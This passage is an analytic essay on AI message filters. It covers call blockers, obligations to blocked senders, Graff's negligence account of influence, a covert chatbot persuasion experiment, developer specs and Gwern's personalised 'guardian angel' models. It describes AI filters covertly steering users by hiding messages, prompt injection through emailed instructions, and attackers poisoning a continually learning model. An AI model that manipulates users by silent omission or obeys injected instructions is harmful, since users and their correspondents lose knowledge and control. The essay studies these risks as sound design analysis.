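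The study had no control group, however, and the authors say their results cannot establish cause and effect. People may apply for a call blocker during an unusually bad spell, in which case some would have felt better three months later anyway. The team that supplied the devices also made the follow-up calls, so grateful users may have wanted to please them.

The evidence is thinnest for people with dementia. National Trading Standards' *Successful project blocks over 100000 nuisance calls* describes an earlier project that gave out more than 1,500 devices, some to people with dementia. It reports that three-quarters of the users surveyed no longer felt at risk from phone scams, but does not break this result down by condition. The Scottish Government notes that many people with dementia could not reliably keep a diary of their calls. Researchers therefore have to rely on device records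 and relatives, and neither can show whether the person misses anyone.

Even so, strict settings can be the right choice. Nation.Cymru reports that an 85-year-old Welsh woman was receiving dozens of nuisance calls a day. Her niece arrived to find her searching for her bank card while a scammer waited on the phone. Trading standards officers set her device to accept only trusted callers. For someone in her position, the protection is probably worth missing a call from an unfamiliar number. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, because the device will block an old friend who changes numbers, and she may not remember to ask why the friend stopped calling.

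These trials mostly concern strangers, so they give little support for cutting off relatives. They also give limited reason to expect that blocking would help the widower, because he would put the suitor on his list of trusted callers himself.

### What a blocked sender is owed

A sender has no general right to another adult's attention. The woman does not need anyone's permission to block her sister, just as American householders do not have to give reasons for refusing an advertiser's mail. Telling the sister might be kind, but whether to do so is the woman's decision.

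The sister has a stronger complaint if the filter blocked her without the woman's knowledge. She may respond to a silence the woman didn't choose, for example by no longer sending news of their father. The filter should therefore notify the woman first, so that she can restore contact or confirm the block as her own decision.

American telephone rules treat a company's decision to block a call differently from a subscriber's. *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), an order from the federal telecoms regulator, the FCC, requires a phone company that blocks a call based on its own analysis to immediately send the caller a notification code. The company must also provide a contact for disputes and give a status update within 24 hours. Subscribers can ask for a list of the calls blocked this way. When the subscriber chose the block, the company may use a different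 code, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Expands Call Blocking Requirements for Voice Service Providers*.

These rules suit call centres, which have equipment to log the codes and staff to pursue a dispute. The sister would need a plain sentence, such as "Your message was not delivered", and an easy way to respond. The filter could let her send a single message to someone the woman has chosen, perhaps their brother, who could decide whether to pass it on.

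Telling a sender that he has been blocked can be dangerous if he is violent. A man who learns that his former partner has blocked him may turn up at her door, and the risk is greatest soon after she leaves him. Even a neutral delivery failure notice could alert him. An appeal through one of her friends or relatives would give him another way to reach her, and he could start harassing that person. The filter should therefore notify the sender only if the user explicitly agrees.

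For a woman blocking a suitor, silent quarantine may be safer than notifying her of his messages or deleting them. The messages go to a folder she never has to open, where a lawyer or trusted friend can check them for threats and keep them as evidence for the police. The filter should not notify the suitor either, because he would then know to try a new number.

The former spouse is an easier case if he is rude but not dangerous. The mother can tell him that she will read messages about the children only in a co-parenting app. He then knows how to reach her about a changed pick-up time, and she doesn't have to keep his insults on her phone.

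A user can also plan for exceptions before blocking someone. The woman may want no contact with her sister but still want to know if their father is dying. She could ask their brother to phone her with that news, so that she doesn't have to rely on the filter to recognise it.

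## Who controls the filter

A filter that hides a message also hides the reasons in it. If a woman never reads that her father is asking for her, she can't weigh his wish against her job and her children. A filter therefore influences its user even when it adds nothing of its own, and whoever sets its rules has some control over what the user decides.

A filter can influence its user well beyond the text it hides. Suppose the mother's former spouse sends 20 messages in a month, eight of them with an insult, and her filter removes the insults and delivers the rest, as she asked. She starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that he has become calmer. She would expect a calmer man to include an insult in one message out of ten, whereas the man she divorced did so in four out of ten. If she forgets about the filter, 20 polite messages should make her 99.7% sure that he has changed, and she may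 let the children spend the whole summer with him. If she knew about the eight insults, she would be almost certain that he hadn't changed.

### Graff on a wrong that nobody intends

Nobody manipulated the mother, on most definitions, because nobody meant to mislead her. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that selecting what people see can still wrong them.

Graff's main example is Alice, who plans to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening her social media feed shows her post after post of friends at a party. She grows dissatisfied with her life, and when an advertisement for concert tickets appears, she buys two. The feed's algorithm has learnt from data that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such posts.

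It is hard to say who manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully managed to reveal any. Each employee may truthfully deny having intended the result. Few people would want to rest the charge on the intentions of an algorithm. Graff therefore drops intention and proposes that online influence is wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, if

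1. it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk, and
2. the influencer could refrain from it.

This makes the wrong a kind of negligence. A housing company is to blame if a building it neglected collapses on the tenants, whatever the company intended. No one has to prove that a particular user lost autonomy either, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if they never fall ill.

Graff holds that autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit their own commitments and plans often enough. Alice may have a good reason to go to a concert. But if her feed keeps targeting her weak moments, she will spend evening after evening acting for reasons that have little to do with the life she chose, and so are not really her own.

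Graff writes about social media feeds and excludes messenger apps, but the argument also applies to a filter, except that a filter hides reasons from people instead of showing them tempting ones. Graff points out that a dentist's ability to relieve someone's pain is a reason for that person to go, even if they don't know about it. Likewise, the father's wish is still a reason for the woman to visit, but she can't act on it if a filter hides it from her.

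### The test case of a chosen filter

The mother's choice of her filter helps with the second condition, because she had decided to stop reading insults and the filter supports that decision. But she did not decide to believe that her former spouse had mellowed. The maker could have predicted that belief and prevented it with a monthly count of hidden insults. By Graff's standard, leaving out the count is a small wrong, even to a user who asked for every deletion.

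Read strictly, the standard would condemn too much, because every filter makes mistakes and so predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk. Having no filter also carries a risk, since it leaves the widower alone with the suitor. Graff instead treats influence as a problem when it will probably leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. A scam filter for the widower easily meets this standard. A filter that silently hides a relative's messages probably fails it when most of its blocks are mistakes.

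A filter could also meet the second condition, keeping the man's life coherent, by hiding everything sent by the friend who wants to convert him, since a religious life is not among his plans. But Graff accepts that autonomous people revise their commitments in response to new experiences and insights. A filter that protected the man's commitments by removing such experiences would keep him consistent but prevent him from revising them.

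### How much hidden influence changes minds

A large experiment suggests that hidden influence often changes people's views very little, which would make these worries less serious. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

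Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question that made people choose a side, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the kind of persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured has not shown up in the real world at all.

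This is good news about chatbots that slip in arguments. It says much less about a filter that leaves messages out, for several reasons.

The covert chatbot added arguments to what people already knew, and they could ignore any they found weak. They can't assess a message that a filter has withheld. The chatbot also could make its case only when the user brought up the policy, which may not happen often in eight weeks, whereas a filter acts on every message. And people hear about economic policy from many other sources, so one chatbot's slant has less effect. The woman may have only one way to learn that her father is asking for her.

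Velez and colleagues measured how much people changed, but a filter can also have an effect by preventing change. Suppose seven in ten women would visit their father after reading their sister's message, and only one in ten would visit without it. A filter that hides the message would prevent six visits for every ten women, but a survey of their attitudes before and after would find no change. An experiment on omission would have to withhold messages from a random subset of people who had agreed to this beforehand, then compare what they did with what the rest did.

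The result is a warning about the visible parts of a filter, because open persuasion worked far better than hidden persuasion, and a note such as "your sister is trying to make you feel guilty" is open persuasion. Someone who set the filter to turn the woman against her sister might get further with slanted notes than by withholding messages, although the woman could at least see the notes and object to them.

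### What the developers' documents leave open

If people use general-purpose assistants as filters, the assistants' behaviour will depend partly on what their developers have trained them to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its intentions in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). It calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but adds that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision.

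Anthropic mostly sides with the user on paternalism. The technology news site The Decoder quotes it as wanting Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Under the January 2026 text, Claude should weigh welfare against autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who asks, and generally favour autonomy. The widower's payment to the suitor is such an activity, so Claude should presumably warn him and then respect his decision.

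The same text forbids Claude from manipulating people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. A filter that blocks messages without notice does badly on this test.

Senders get less attention. The constitution says Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. The sister is not a principal, so Claude should treat any instructions in her message as information about the message. But Claude should not deceive or harm outsiders like her on a principal's behalf.

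OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions prohibit models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering. This is especially relevant to a filter, but the ban concerns the model's own agenda, and a filter usually carries out someone else's.

Both companies leave the hard cases open. Suppose the woman tells Claude to hide her sister's guilt trips, and one of them includes the news that their father is in intensive care. Her instruction then conflicts with her interest in knowing. Or suppose the son sets up the widower's filter through an app. He and his father are then both the user, in different senses. Neither document settles whether silence counts as deceiving a sister who believes her message has arrived.

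Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgement rather than write a rule for each such case. It acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Users also need predictability and testability from a filter that blocks messages. Judgement is easier to accept in a filter that only warns, because the user can overrule it on the spot. A company could also train a separate model for filtering, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

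### Gwern's guardian angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, would prefer a filter with no company's values in it. The essay was partly inspired by a great-aunt who had received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself to answer the phone and screened everything through her daughter. Gwern expects to need similar help within a few years, as AI attacks improve.

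The proposed helper is a language model trained to emulate one person, whom Gwern calls the principal. (Forethought's "guardian angel" is a different tool, which only warns.) It would work roughly like this:

1. Developers start from a model with as little of the usual chatbot personality as possible and train it on the person's emails, chat logs and past sessions, until it can predict what that person would say.
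2. When the model is unsure what the person would want, it asks.
3. It trains on the answer straight away, so that it should not make the same mistake twice. Most chatbots, by contrast, stop learning when their developer releases them.
4. It uses what it has learnt to direct other AI agents and to screen all incoming messages for attacks.

Gwern thinks a model that has learnt to be one particular person would also be harder to trick. A general chatbot will follow instructions from anyone, so an instruction hidden in an email can sometimes take control of it. The personal model would respond to the email as that person would, and would have no reason to obey an emailed instruction to send passwords to a stranger.

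Under the essay's principle of "mental sovereignty", a guardian angel must not guide its user in any way that does not come from the user, so it must exclude the developer's constitution and terms of service. This would remove the gap between the user and whoever sets the filter, and it seems like a good way to meet Graff's demand that people act on reasons that fit their own plans. But the developers would still have to get the copy right, and Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026. The first users would be executives and researchers rather than the pensioners whom scammers target.

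### Objections to a filter that copies its user

One of the readers who raised objections online had tried to train models to match their own behaviour. They reported that the results were always heavily biased and that they had no way to tell a model that shared their goals from one that flattered them. That reader also imagined a guardian angel that deletes an unfinished project because it predicts that the user will never finish it and needs the storage space. A message filter might similarly hide the friend's invitation to a service because the man would probably have declined. He would then have no chance to decide for himself, and people sometimes make choices they didn't expect to make.

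Gwern anticipates part of this, saying that a guardian angel is supposed to help its user develop and warning against settling for "mediocrity and stasis". Some readers wanted to go further by having the model challenge its user's blind spots, or even play a "guardian devil" that argues against the user's plans. But the training rewards the model for predicting the person as they are, so a filter trained that way would tend to reproduce the woman's irritation with the sister.

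Another objection is that people have no single set of wishes to copy. Their stated preferences conflict with their behaviour, and both change. One reader asked whether a guardian angel should find better odds for someone addicted to sports betting or help them stop. The same reader noted that a person losing their faith might want help to stay committed at one time and help to leave at another. Gwern's reply to such puzzles is that the model can just ask. That works for most things, but the answer depends on when it asks. The widower would tell it to deliver the suitor's letters because of the infatuation that the filter was meant to guard against. Instructions he gave in advance could help, within the limits on such commitments described earlier.

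The third objection is that an attacker can deceive the copy. A reader argued that a persona is only a thin layer over a model that continues whatever text it reads. Attackers would switch from giving orders to supplying false information about who the user is, or to "teaching" the model to reflect on its preferences in a way that leads where they want. Continual learning may make this worse. If the filter trains on the widower's correspondence, the suitor has written much of its training data, and after ten weeks a faithful copy of the widower might love the suitor too.

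People need protection from manipulators because their own judgement can fail, and a guardian angel that copies the user may fail in the same places. This seems the most damaging objection to using one as a filter. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from someone who differs from the user, as the great-aunt's daughter does. A filter that knew less about the widower's feelings and more about other victims' bank transfers would probably protect him better.

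### Rules and logs that users can read

Users need some way to find out what the filter is doing, whoever builds it. The simplest is to show them its rules. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some evidence that this works. Participants chatted with a persuasive AI about one of 60 British policy proposals, and some first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and reproduced its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a label alone had a small effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before such a chat and, in one of its studies, added the model's specific motives.

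For the mother's filter, the equivalent would be a short page of rules such as "Cut insults from the children's father" and "Always deliver dates, times and anything about the children's health". She could notice that a rule was missing, but she could not tell from the page what the filter's model counts as an insult, because the model may apply a rule strangely. To check that, she would have to see what the filter has held back.

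Gwern suggests storing everything a guardian angel does in an append-only log, a record that software can add to but not rewrite. A filter could keep such a log of held messages, with the sender, the time, the original text and the rule that applied. In the earlier mailbox example, the filter flagged 246 messages a year, so a monthly summary would have about 20 entries. The woman could read that in a few minutes and would see four or five entries from people she trusts. The mother's summary would show that her former spouse had written eight insults that month, which would correct her impression of him without her having to read them.

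A log also creates risks. The widower could find all the suitor's letters in one place, and a controlling husband who gets hold of his wife's phone could see who has been writing to her. The user should therefore be able to lock the log or delete it, perhaps leaving only a count of the entries. A log still seems the most useful remedy, since the others depend on knowing what the filter did.

### Where the filter runs and who tests it

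A filter that runs on the user's own phone keeps private messages away from its maker and from anyone who hacks or subpoenas the maker. But it may still not serve the user's interests, because the maker trained the model and sends the updates, and running the model on a phone doesn't remove any slant it has.

Gwern also doubts that home computers are safe enough. Thieves and relatives can reach them, and most people don't want to maintain a server. The essay recommends locked-down cloud machines that prove cryptographically which software they are running (attestation). This would show the woman that her filter runs the version its maker published, but not that this version is good. One reader objected that attackers could still shut down the servers or turn them against their users. Local models may be enough for simple warnings, since weaker wardens in Wachowiak and colleagues' study gave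 most of the protection that stronger ones did.

Finding out whether a filter is slanted requires testing it on many messages. Suppose a filter wrongly hides 2% of ordinary honest messages but 4% of honest messages that favour a certain religion. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1,140 messages of each kind. An outside organisation can generate those in an afternoon and send them to test accounts, much as researchers did in the dispute over political email. A user whose friend writes to him about religion would need years to collect as many, and he would first have to know which ones the filter had hidden.

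Audits suit filters that treat all users alike, but they work much less well for a guardian angel, because each copy has different weights and is supposed to behave differently. Gwern accepts this and says that the only meaningful evaluation has a sample of one, with the user as judge. But the user does not know what the filter has withheld. The more closely a filter fits one person, the harder it is for anyone else to notice that it has gone wrong. A compromise would be to let users personalise a few readable settings on a shared model that auditors can test.

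### Who pays for it

Money may matter more than any of this. Graff traces much of the harm from social media feeds to algorithms that companies train to maximise clicks and time on the platform. A filter would have even more useful data for this, because it reads what people's families and lovers write to them. In 2017 The Australian reported that, according to a leaked document, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. A filter would hardly need to detect the woman's guilt about her father, since her sister states it outright, and an airline might pay well to advertise flights home at that moment.

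Komoroske (2026) noted in *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26* that ChatGPT was going to carry advertisements. Gwern argues that chatbot companies have an incentive to "farm" their users with advertisements and subscriptions. A firm separation would bar the filter's maker from using filtered messages to target advertisements, and from taking money from senders to deliver their messages or hold back their rivals' messages. Auditors could test the second rule by sending similar messages from paying and non-paying companies. The first rule is harder to verify from outside, but running the filter locally helps, because a maker that never receives the messages can't sell information from them.

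Charging users directly removes the advertiser but not every bad incentive. A company funded by subscriptions gains when its customers feel surrounded by manipulators, and it can make them feel this way by lowering the threshold and announcing how many attacks it has stopped. The mother would see a large number each month and renew her subscription, but she would have to open the log to find out how many of those attacks were real.
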